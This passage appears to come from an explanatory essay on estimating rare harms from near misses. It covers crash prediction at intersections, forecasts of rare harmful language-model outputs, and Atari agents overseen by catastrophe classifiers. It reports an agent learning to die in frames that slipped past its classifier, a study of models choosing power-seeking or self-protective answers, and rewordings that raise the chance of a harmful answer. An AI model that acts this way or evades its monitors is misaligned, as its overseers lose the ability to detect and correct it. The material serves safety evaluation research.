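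A later test used six times as much film per site. In *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting*, Hussain, Ali and colleagues (2024) recorded three intersections in Queensland, Australia, for 12 hours a day on four weekdays. They studied rear-end conflicts and treated each traffic-light cycle as a block. Their model predicted 4.7, 10.4 and 6 crashes over five years, while the records for similar days, hours and weather contained 6, 16 and 9. The predictions were 22% to 35% too low, much closer than most of the Indiana results, but all three prediction intervals ran from zero to about 30.

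Both studies needed an existing intersection to film. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) wanted a method that planners could use before building an intersection. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, they simulated five hours of traffic at each of five intersections in Leeds, England, using a driver behaviour model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic in 19 countries. They fitted the Pareto distribution to the simulated near misses and compared the results with police records for 2021 to 2023, which contained 17 crashes in all.

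When Liu and colleagues fitted each hour separately and averaged the predictions, all five averages fell within the range implied by the crash records, with an average error of 0.61 crashes a year. When they pooled the same five hours before fitting, only three predictions fell within range, although the average error dropped slightly to 0.56. At one intersection, pooling changed the prediction from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01. The errors were small in large part because crash counts were low. Guessing one crash a year everywhere would have given an average error of 0.53 and four predictions within range.

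The accuracy of crash estimates also depends on the choice of method and threshold. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* compares the two methods on 4,189 lane changes. According to Hussain and colleagues, the threshold method did better, but the prediction errors were fairly large. *A cross comparison of different extreme value modeling techniques*, which uses data from four intersections in Surrey, British Columbia, reports more accurate crash estimates with a varying threshold than with a fixed one.

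### Whether near misses and crashes have the same causes

More film can reduce the uncertainty in k, but it can't show that crashes belong to the same tail as near misses. A driver who brakes late has a near miss, and one who brakes even later may crash, but a driver looking at a phone may never brake. *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018) notes that some researchers regard conflicts and crashes as mutually exclusive events, and that traditional approaches don't explain how a conflict becomes a crash.

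*Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) provides some of the clearest evidence for this objection. It uses data from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded drivers on video during everyday trips. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, drivers reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in only 5 of 14 crashes. Part of this difference comes from the definition, because an event counted as a near-crash only if it required someone to take rapid evasive action. But the difference also shows that a sample of near misses largely leaves out drivers who fail to react, who are much more likely to appear among the crashes.

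An invented example shows how this can make the extrapolation fail. Suppose that in 999 of every 1,000 dangerous encounters the driver is attentive and brakes in time, and that these encounters have the shape −0.2 from the earlier table. In the remaining one, the driver is distracted and crashes. A sample of 200 encounters has an 82% chance of containing no distracted driver. A model fitted to such a sample would predict no crashes, however well it matched the data, although the true rate is one in 1,000. The theorem could still hold for all the encounters together, but only beyond a limit so strict that most of the remaining encounters involved distracted drivers, and the analyst would then be counting crashes instead of estimating them from near misses.

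One reply is to define near misses by their cause. *Identification of Failure-Caused Traffic Conflicts in Tracking Systems* describes Tarko's definition of a conflict as an event that begins with a failure and would end in a crash if nobody took evasive action. A crash and a near miss can then begin with the same failure and differ only in whether someone responds in time. This definition would presumably exclude the queueing cars that produced the prediction of 387. The distracted driver remains a problem, though, unless the sample includes enough late responses to show how often drivers don't respond at all.

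In a more empirical reply, Guo and colleagues found no contributing factor that was present in crashes but absent from near-crashes. Each additional near-crash was associated with a 23% higher crash frequency for that driver. Adding near-crashes to the crash data made estimates of risk factors more precise but consistently too low, so a factor that looks dangerous in the combined data is probably at least that dangerous in crashes. They think many events became crashes rather than near-crashes mainly because the driver failed to react, but argue that researchers can still use near-crashes to study risk factors.

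This is good evidence that near misses can help find dangerous habits or places, but weaker evidence that they can predict a crash rate. The ratio of crashes to near-crashes varied with traffic density, road alignment and road surface, so no single conversion factor would work everywhere. Extreme value theory avoids a fixed ratio by fitting the tail of each site's own distribution, but it assumes that crashes follow that tail. According to *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), the validity of such substitutes depends on whether they lead to the same conclusions as crash data, and therefore on the purpose of the study.

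The Leeds simulations suggest that simulated near misses can be realistic even when simulated crashes are not. The learned driver model produced 27 crashes in five simulated hours at one intersection, equivalent to 47,304 a year, where the police had recorded fewer than three a year. At three of the other intersections it produced none. Liu and colleagues think the training data contained many near misses but hardly any crashes, so the model hadn't learned how people come to crash. Builders who want to replace real harms with simulated ones therefore can't take realistic near misses as evidence that the simulated harms are realistic too.

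### What a detector builder gains

The builder of a harm detector can use near misses to estimate the base rate before many harms have occurred. Near misses also provide a graded severity score. An encounter at 0.4 seconds was closer to harm than one at 1.4 seconds, and a classifier can learn from that difference even if neither ended in a crash.

Salah and colleagues point out that time to collision can support a warning during an encounter, but post-encroachment time can be observed only once the second road user has arrived. Post-encroachment time, the measure used in Indiana, can therefore help estimate a rate or identify a dangerous intersection, but it can't warn the drivers involved.

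Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures*, built a risk score without training on any crashes or near-crashes. A neural network learns how much space road users normally leave between them in a given situation, taking account of factors such as speed. The score depends on how many encounters in the same situation it would take for the observed spacing to have an even chance of being the smallest. If q is the probability of a larger spacing, that number n satisfies

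q^n = 0.5,

and the score is the base-10 logarithm of n. If only one encounter in 1,000 is as close as the observed one, n is about 693 and the score is 2.8.

Jiao and colleagues tested the score on 2,591 real crashes and near-crashes. A basic version scored 0.9 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy and gave a median warning of 2.6 seconds. This is strong evidence that a detector can learn a lot about danger from normal driving. But the measure includes precision, which depends on how common dangerous events are in the test, and they are far rarer on the road.

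The test also needed labelled events, and the collection that Jiao and colleagues prepared for it contained 4,593 near-crashes but only 282 crashes. If a detector caught all 282, the rule of three would support only the claim that it misses fewer than about 1.1% of such crashes. The larger number of near-crashes would support a stronger claim about detecting near-crashes, but extending that claim to crashes would raise the objection about mechanism again. The collection also left out collisions with vehicles behind the car because the recording equipment had only forward radar.

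Without labelled harms, a test can end up comparing one model with another. Hussain and colleagues trained a second model to forecast crash risk 20 to 25 minutes ahead. They had no record of the true risk in each traffic light cycle, so they measured the forecasts against their own extreme value model's estimates. The errors were small, but the forecasts could match those estimates almost perfectly and still be wrong about crashes.

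The approach also needs a measure of how close each event came to harm, because a record of only whether harm occurred has no tail to extrapolate. On the road, this closeness is measured in seconds, and for a language model it can be measured with output probabilities.

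## Language models: forecasting rare outputs from small tests

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. It can therefore refuse a query many times and then give a harmful answer to the same query. A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that a sampled answer will show a particular bad behaviour. It measures how close a harmless answer came to being harmful, much as the time gap between two cars measures how close they came to colliding. If the model refuses two queries, one with an elicitation probability of one in 1,000 and the other with one in a billion, the first came much closer to producing a harmful answer.

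Small probabilities matter because people send language models billions of queries a day. If a developer samples one answer to each of 1,000 queries and none is harmful, the zero-failure bound is 0.3%. A rate just below that would still produce almost 3 million harmful answers across a billion similar queries.

Sampling a model repeatedly on the same query can reveal harmful answers that a single answer can miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models with downloadable weights. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

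### Ten scores and a straight line

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to forecast how likely the riskiest of many more queries is to produce a bad behaviour. They first measure each test query's elicitation probability p, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. If the behaviour is writing one particular sentence, testers can calculate p from the model's token probabilities in a single pass, without sampling. For a broader behaviour, they have to sample many answers to each query and count how many show it.

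They then convert each p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p).

The score rises with p and can take any value, so extending a line through the scores never leads to a probability above 1.

Next, they rank the test queries by score. The *survival probability* of a score is the share of queries that score at least as high, which for the third-highest of 1,000 scores is about 3/1,000. Using only the ten highest scores, they fit a straight line:

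ln(survival probability) = a × score + b.

The forecast for the riskiest of n queries comes from setting the survival probability to 1/n, solving for the score and converting that score back into a probability.

Here is an invented example. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries, and the ten highest scores lie on a line that runs from an elicitation probability of one in a million for the tenth-riskiest query to one in 10,000 for the riskiest. The fit gives a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. The last two rows of the table extend the line beyond the test:

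| Share of queries at least this risky | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (tenth-highest in the test) | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (highest in the test) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1.7% |

The probabilities in the first two rows are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so the exponent shrinks by a third when the number of queries grows tenfold. Extending the line means assuming that the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with every further tenfold increase.

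The developer may also want to know the chance that the model gives at least one harmful answer when it answers each query once. In the test, this chance was about one in 6,000, so the developer would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. If the line holds, the chance is about 12% for 100,000 queries and nearly 75% for a million. The riskiest of the 100,000 queries contributes less than two percentage points of the 12%, and the rest comes from many queries with smaller risks.

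The forecast is sensitive to the ten scores behind it and can change by a larger factor than they do. If the riskiest test query had a probability of 0.003% instead of 0.01%, and the line ran through that point, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 1.7% to about 0.3%.

Jones and colleagues choose a straight line because extreme value theory, which the road studies also used, predicts one when the tail's shape parameter k is zero. Estimating k from a few near misses was a major source of error at the Indiana intersections. Setting k to zero in advance avoids that error but makes the forecast wrong if the true value is different. Jones and colleagues chose zero partly by analogy with training, where a language model's errors fall in a regular way as developers put in more effort. Picking the riskiest of n queries is also a kind of optimisation, so they expected a similar pattern.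 The forecasts' performance is a stronger argument for the choice than this analogy.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a language model wrote 100,000 queries designed to obtain harmful information. They divided these queries into test and deployment sets, forecast the highest elicitation probability in the deployment set, and compared the forecast with the actual value. The test sets had 100 to 1,000 queries, and the deployment sets had 10,000 to 90,000. They ran the experiment on two Anthropic models from 2024 and on the versions of both from before safety training.

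As a baseline, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries, not just the riskiest. The table gives the average error of each method in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the deployment | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
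| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, but 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. For both figures to hold, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Most forecasts were therefore good enough to plan with, but a minority were too inaccurate to be useful. The actual probabilities in this experiment were mostly tiny, so even a miss by a factor of 3,000 could be a small difference in absolute terms.

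Jones and colleagues also report that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten, whereas the 72% figure includes tests with as few as 100 queries. Larger tests gave more accurate forecasts even when extrapolating by a similar factor. The average error was 2.2 powers of ten when forecasting from 100 queries to 10,000, and 1.2 when forecasting from 1,000 to 90,000. With only 100 queries, the ten highest scores are the top tenth of the sample, which may not be extreme enough to show how the tail behaves.

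The line underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. This is somewhat reassuring, because developers who rely on an underestimate may release a model they would otherwise have held back. But the line is still biased, since it overestimated the risk about two-thirds of the time, and Jones and colleagues found in a related experiment that the overestimate grew as they forecast further ahead.

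Part of the error comes from which queries happen to be in the test set. For the share of queries above a chosen probability, averaging the forecasts from many random test sets cut the error from 0.8 to 0.4 powers of ten, but a developer with only one test set can't do this.

These results concern the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but excludes every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether a telltale keyword appeared anywhere in the answer. Their forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 when they assumed that the riskiest deployment query would be no worse than the riskiest test query. When no test query produced the keyword more than half the time but some deployment query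 did, they forecast this correctly 75% of the time.

Jones and colleagues also studied ordinary use, with no attacker. They had a model write about 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as medicine and sales, then measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was, under each set, to choose a power-seeking or self-protective answer to a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts were off by an average of 0.06 powers of ten, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. Their average error rose to 0.19 when no instructions in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does when it can act freely.

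### When deployment queries differ from test queries

In all of these experiments, the test and deployment queries came from the same source. Jones and colleagues assume that this holds in real use and didn't study what happens when it doesn't. This is the stationarity assumption again, and it is hard to defend for deliberate misuse, because attackers change their queries when the old ones fail. Developers can draw test queries from past use or a small trial release, but neither includes the new queries people will try later.

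Even without such changes, a small test can miss a whole kind of query, just as a sample of ordinary near misses leaves out the distracted driver. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no such query, in which case its ten highest scores would not reflect the trick. Yet a deployment of 100,000 queries has an 86% chance of containing at least one.

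For a single query, though, elicitation probabilities avoid the main objection to using near misses as evidence about road crashes, which is that the two may have different causes. When a model refuses a query and later answers it harmfully, both responses come from the same probability distribution, and p is the actual chance of the harmful one.

Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning and without trying to trick the target model. For one request, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in 8 million chance of answering harmfully with the original wording, but a 28% chance with the riskiest rewording. A test that uses one wording per request can therefore be a very poor guide to the risk when people word their requests differently.

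Forecasts did work when the test included a similar range of wordings. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the rewritten requests to predict how likely the remaining 70% were to include one above a given risk level, and the predictions closely matched the results. But this was an easy test of generalisation, because a random split puts rewordings of nearly every request in both parts.

The experiments were also much smaller than real deployments. Jones and colleagues made forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many queries as they tested, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would require running a billion queries. They expect the line to extend further but, as with road crashes, a good fit within the data doesn't guarantee that it will.

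### Sampling from a model altered to fail

Forecasts like these need an elicitation probability for each test query. If the behaviour is broader than one sentence, testers may have to sample a huge number of answers to estimate that probability. Measuring a rate of one in 100,000 to within about 20% takes roughly 100 harmful answers, which means about 10 million samples.

*Importance sampling* gets the harmful answers from another source. Testers alter the model so that it fails more often, sample from the altered version, and correct for the alteration by giving each answer a weight:

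weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model.

The estimated rate is the total weight of the harmful answers divided by the number of samples.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 answers and the altered model once in ten. If the alteration makes every harmful answer more likely by the same factor, each harmful answer has a weight of 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001. A sample of 1,000 answers from the altered model contains about 100 harmful ones, with a total weight of 0.01. Dividing by 1,000 gives one in 100,000, the original model's rate. The original model would need about 10 million answers to produce as many harmful ones.

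The method can fail badly if the altered model rarely writes some of the original's harmful answers. Suppose the original model also gives a second kind of harmful answer four times in 100,000, which raises the true rate to five in 100,000, but the altered model gives it only once in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 answers from the altered model has a 99% chance of missing the second kind, which makes the estimate five times too low. In the remaining 1% of cases, one such answer usually appears with a weight of 4, and the estimate is about 80 times too high. These errors cancel out over many repetitions, but a tester who runs the method once will probably get the low estimate and see no sign of a problem in the sample.

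Angell and colleagues alter a model by *activation steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the numbers the model computes internally. Strong steering produces more harmful answers but makes the answers less like the original model's. Angell and colleagues limit this difference by blending the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, or by switching back to the original model partway through an answer. The method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

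Angell and colleagues checked the estimates by drawing 10,000 answers per request. Behaviour rarer than about one in 10,000 would usually not appear in such a sample, so the estimate of one in 8 million in the rewording experiment is much less certain than the 28%. The method also requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to a model they can reach only through a company's service.

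### Larger savings and missed failures

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by training a copy of the model to produce them. A penalty during training keeps the copy close to the original, so that it doesn't learn just one unnatural way of causing the event. For most of the 319 events, the "failure" was the appearance of a particular word in the output. Such events are mostly harmless, but their true probabilities can be calculated precisely from the model's token probabilities, even at one in a billion.

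For 50-token outputs and events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples after training to get 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten. Direct sampling would have needed about 92 million. Including training, the method used less than one 800th of the computation on average. It is a poor choice for common events because of the computation needed for training, which brought the total to roughly 60 times that of direct sampling for an event with a probability of about one in 400.

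The largest model in these experiments had only 2.6 billion parameters. Training also needed a signal that rises as the output gets closer to the event. When the event is a particular word, the signal is that word's probability, but someone has to devise a signal for an event such as an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data. Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding a necessary step, such as the delete command, and using the final check to discard attempts in which the agent had not gained the extra permissions.

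In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write more secure code, then tried to measure whether this safety training had worked. In one example, the model failed if it compared two secret codes in a way that could leak information through its running time. A sample of 2,000 answers usually contained no failures before or after training, and the researchers needed a few hundred thousand answers to show that training had reduced the failures.

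The method compares the model's token probabilities before and after training, then pushes them in the opposite direction to the training change until failures become common. In the example, 124 of 1,024 answers then failed. The token probabilities of those failures show how quickly the failure rate changes along this path, so the method can extrapolate in a straight line back to the rare failure rates of the original models. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates found by direct counting, some of which were below one in 10,000. Each estimate used one batch of about 1,000 labelled answers.

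Reichherzer and colleagues also applied importance sampling along the same path. On short expressions, where failures take only one form, the best version was typically within 20% of the direct count. On longer functions, accuracy depended on whether the altered model wrote the same faulty programs as the original. For one task, the altered model wrote none of them, and two estimates were 60 to 80 times too low. For another, one estimate was 11 times too high because a single rare failure received most of the weight.

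The straight line came much closer in both of those cases, but it failed for other versions of the model on the same two tasks. For an earlier version on the first task, the straight line's estimate was five times too high, while importance sampling was at most about 55% too high. For a later version on the second task, the straight line's estimate was eight times too low, and importance sampling was about 20 times too low. Reichherzer and colleagues could explain these errors only because they had direct counts, which take a lot of computation. An auditor without those counts wouldn't know which estimate to trust, although a large disagreement between the two would be a warning.

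### Estimating tail risk from a model's internals

Even tests on an altered model can find only failures that appear in some sample. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has proposed estimating *tail risk*, the probability of a rare and very bad output, from a model's internals. Its researchers want to describe how a network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) vary over normal inputs, then calculate how often they take values that lead to the bad output, even if no sampled input has produced it.

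Wu and Hilton, two of the center's researchers, developed a simple test problem for this idea. A small language model always chooses its most likely next token, and the task is to estimate how often a random input makes it choose a given rare token. Each input either produces the token or doesn't, so there is no elicitation probability. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes Wu and Hilton's proposed method, which records the activations just before the output and splits each into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, so 1,000 inputs yield a million artificial activations. The estimated probability is the share of these that would produce the target.

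The calculation treats the two parts as independent. The method removes correlation between them, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, especially at their extremes. In Parulekar and Liu's tests, the method tended to overestimate probabilities, most strongly for the rarest tokens. It still had an important advantage over importance sampling on inputs, which often found no input that produced the target and so estimated its probability as exactly zero.

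Parulekar and Liu propose using activations differently. Their method starts with a set of typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them and repeats. It then multiplies the shares that survived each round to estimate the target's probability. If half survive each time, 30 rounds reach a probability of about one in a billion. The method was less biased on average, but its errors varied more from one target token to the next.

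These tests used models with only one to four layers, and even for these the true probabilities were hard to establish. Wu and Hilton had run about 4.3 billion inputs for each type of text, but a token with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times in that sample. A 2026 paper by Wu and colleagues, which Parulekar and Liu also describe, avoids sampling by approximating the distribution of activations as they pass through the network. This method can be more accurate than sampling, including for rare events, but so far it applies only to networks with random weights and simple random inputs. Trained language models have far more complicated structure, so the method is still far from being able to measure the risk of a deployed system.

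### Scoring an estimate that is too low

Choosing between these estimators requires a decision about which mistakes are worse. One score that researchers use for rare-event estimates, the Itakura–Saito loss, compares an estimate e with the true probability q:

loss = q/e − ln(q/e) − 1.

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, however rare the event.

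The heavier penalty for low estimates makes sense for a serious harm, but a single infinite loss makes average results impossible to compare. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by using the true probabilities to adjust the estimates before scoring them, but nobody would have those probabilities in practice. Parulekar and Liu's score gives an estimate of zero a large but finite penalty, and a setting controls how much worse it is to be too low than too high.

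Changing that setting reversed the ranking of the two activation methods. Parulekar and Liu's method did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, apart from a near tie on the two-layer model. Wu and Hilton's method did better when underestimates counted much more, because its errors were mostly overestimates. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model might reasonably prefer Wu and Hilton's method. But a developer deciding which of 100 possible failures to investigate first would waste effort on its inflated estimates.

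### The judge of what counts as harmful

These methods greatly reduce the number of real harms needed to estimate a rate. A developer can estimate how often a model gives harmful answers before anyone outside the laboratory has received one. The harmful answers in the test are near misses, since the testers discard them. Sampling the model can't measure how much damage such an answer would do in the world.

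A human or automated judge still has to decide which answers are harmful, and its mistakes matter more as harm becomes rarer. Suppose one answer in 100,000 is harmful, and the judge flags every harmful answer but also flags one safe answer in 10,000. It would flag about 11 answers in 100,000, making the estimate about 11 times too high. Importance sampling doesn't correct this, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers, including by mistake. A judge that missed half of the harmful answers but flagged no safe ones would only halve the estimate.

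A judge's false alarm rate has to be well below the rate it is helping to measure. By the rule of three, a judge has to assess about 3 million safe answers without a mistake to show that it wrongly flags fewer than one in a million. A more reliable authority has to confirm that those answers were safe. Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by looking for particular words, and Reichherzer and colleagues by running tests on the code. No such mechanical check exists for answers that might help someone build a weapon. Angell and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and warn that such judges make mistakes and that a capable misaligned model could produce harm that the judge doesn't detect.

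The definition of harm can also change after the test. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimated how often a small model wrote highly toxic stories, then reused the same samples after lowering the threshold for counting a story as toxic. Two methods that steer sampling towards the original definition were accurate to within 8% under that definition, but their estimates were about 60% too low under the broadest one. Both methods had concentrated on the most toxic stories and seldom produced the milder ones that now counted.

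Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that samples only from the original model. It pauses partway through generating a batch of answers, groups the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to become toxic, and continues more copies of those that seem likelier to and fewer of the rest. Each copy gets a smaller weight, so the estimate is correct on average under any definition of toxicity. In the same test, the best versions of this method gave estimates within about 3% of the reference rate as the definition broadened.

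In the main comparison, at a rate of about one in 80,000, the best version was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling. The average estimate over 40 runs was close to the truth, but estimates from single runs varied by more than the rate itself. Testers who expect the definition to change may still prefer this method to a faster one that they would then have to run again.

The same tools could help test a harm detector. If harmful answers occur once in 100,000 queries, and harmful answers that the detector misses occur once in 10 million, its miss rate is 1%. An altered model can supply hundreds of harmful answers for such a test, and builders could also train the detector on them, as some misuse detectors are trained on generated attacks. But the requirement of 299 harms to claim a miss rate below 1% assumes that each harm counts equally. Suppose that, of 1,000 harmful answers,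 one has a weight of 1,000 and the rest have a weight of 1. A standard formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights, which gives about four. If the sample had not included the heavily weighted answer, the formula would have given 999, and the builders would not have known that their test was nearly worthless.

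## Atari agents: a detector trained on blocked catastrophes

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties, so it normally finds out that an action is disastrous by taking it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person block disastrous actions just before they took effect. They then used the blocked actions to train a classifier that took over the blocking, so in principle no harm had to occur for the classifier to learn.

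The researchers defined one catastrophe in each of three Atari games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For about 4.5 hours, a human overseer watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the overseer substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network to imitate the overseer's decisions and set its threshold to avoid misses, even though this caused more false alarms. This classifier replaced the overseer for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

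### What got through in each game

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With it, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but an agent dying at the lower rate would still lose about 1,600 lives in 16 million frames.

The Pong classifier also blocked every catastrophe by agents that had played no part in its training, including one that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. This is better evidence than blocking every catastrophe by a careful agent, which would seldom have tested the classifier. But the forbidden zone in Pong is very easy to recognise. The classifier learned it from about 120 catastrophic examples, far fewer than the thousands that a worst-case training bound can require.

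An earlier Road Runner classifier had failed. Agents in this game often discover that dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of the first level, where they score more than on the second. The classifier blocked the usual ways of doing this, and deaths were rare for a long time, but after 16 million frames they became almost as frequent as for an agent without oversight. The agent had learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. These frames looked unlike the training data, and the classifier failed to block the deaths.

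The agent earned more reward by dying, so its ordinary trial and error amounted to a search for deaths that the classifier would miss, although nobody had designed it as an attack. The agent's behaviour changed in response to the classifier, so a test on the early data could not have measured the later miss rate.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames. Retraining cut deaths by a factor of 20, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. When a training set contains few catastrophes, a handful of wrong labels can be a large share of the useful examples. The method also depends on the overseer noticing catastrophes. That was easy in these games, but Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands in their test.

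### A safer agent supplies fewer examples

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N.

Here t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120:

0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

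Collecting the examples took so little time because the untrained agent tried something catastrophic once in every 166 observations, which supplied about 27 examples an hour. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and ρ, the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, they would have seen one example every 22 hours, and collecting the same 120 would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching.

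A system's builders can therefore collect examples fastest while it still behaves badly. But a beginner's mistakes may be a poor guide to a skilled agent's, as the Road Runner failure showed. Waiting for the skilled agent's mistakes takes much longer, and the wait grows as the agent becomes safer. For the constructed monitor, where one interaction in a million is harmful, a person who spent 0.8 seconds on each interaction would need about 7.6 years of nonstop watching to see 299 harms.

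Some catastrophes also become possible only late in a task. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing the agent would take at least a year and conclude that their method would not scale to such games.

"Trial without Error" suggests several ways to reduce the time a person must spend supervising. An agent could deliberately seek out catastrophes early in training, which lowers ρ, or the person could explain each decision so that the classifier needs fewer examples. The person could also take breaks while the agent is far from danger, but a program would then have to decide when to call them back without missing any new kind of catastrophe, so it would itself have to be a reliable detector. Agents that learn faster can increase the supervision time, because they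 stop making the mistakes that the classifier needs as examples.

### Agents that forget their catastrophes

Saunders and colleagues tested a simpler approach, which was to penalize agents for catastrophes without blocking them and let the agents learn to avoid them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain by causing a catastrophe. The penalized agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the three games.

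One possible explanation was that the Pong agent chose its actions partly at random. Another was that it kept learning and lost what it had learned before. To separate these, the researchers counted how often a trained agent attempted a catastrophe per episode, with the classifier still there to block it:

| How the agent chose its actions | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its learned probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
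| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning, but switching off learning reduced the attempts in both rows. This points to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses what it learned from situations it no longer encounters. An agent that avoids catastrophes stops receiving examples of them and then forgets to avoid them. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 30%.

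Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, addressed this by storing the examples permanently. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, their method files the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. A second network, the *fear model*, trains on equal numbers of both and estimates the probability F that a catastrophe is close. The agent then learns from a reduced estimate of each action's value:

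value = reward + best expected future value − λ × F(next state),

where λ sets the strength of the fear. The dangerous states stay in the store, so the fear model keeps seeing them long after the agent has stopped visiting them. Replaying the stored catastrophes more often to the agent itself did not work.

In a toy game where the reward increases towards the edge of a cliff, ordinary agents kept falling off throughout training. Every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In a pole-balancing game, the result depended on how early the fear model gave warning. When it flagged only the last five moves before a fall, the warning came too late for the agent to recover, so Lipton and colleagues extended the danger period to 20 moves.

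Atari agents with a fear model scored more points in both Asteroids and Seaquest. They also lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but in Seaquest they lost lives about as often as they did without it. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the Seaquest agent had found a way of playing in which the extra points outweighed the deaths. A fear model only makes dangerous actions less attractive to the agent, whereas a blocker prevents them. The fear model also learns from catastrophes that have happened, while Saunders and colleagues' classifier can learn from blocked ones.

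*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) avoids forgetting by recording every catastrophic combination of situation and action in a lookup table and barring the agent from repeating it. When ten agents shared one table, they reached the best policy about ten times as fast as agents with separate tables. But the table can't generalise, so it needs one harm for every combination it blocks. The simulated world had about 2 × 10^25 possible arrangements of hazards, and the method worked because a few of them were much more common than the rest. The method also requires an agent that can recognise which action caused the catastrophe, and a world in which exactly the same situation can recur.

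### Sampling from a guess about where catastrophes lie

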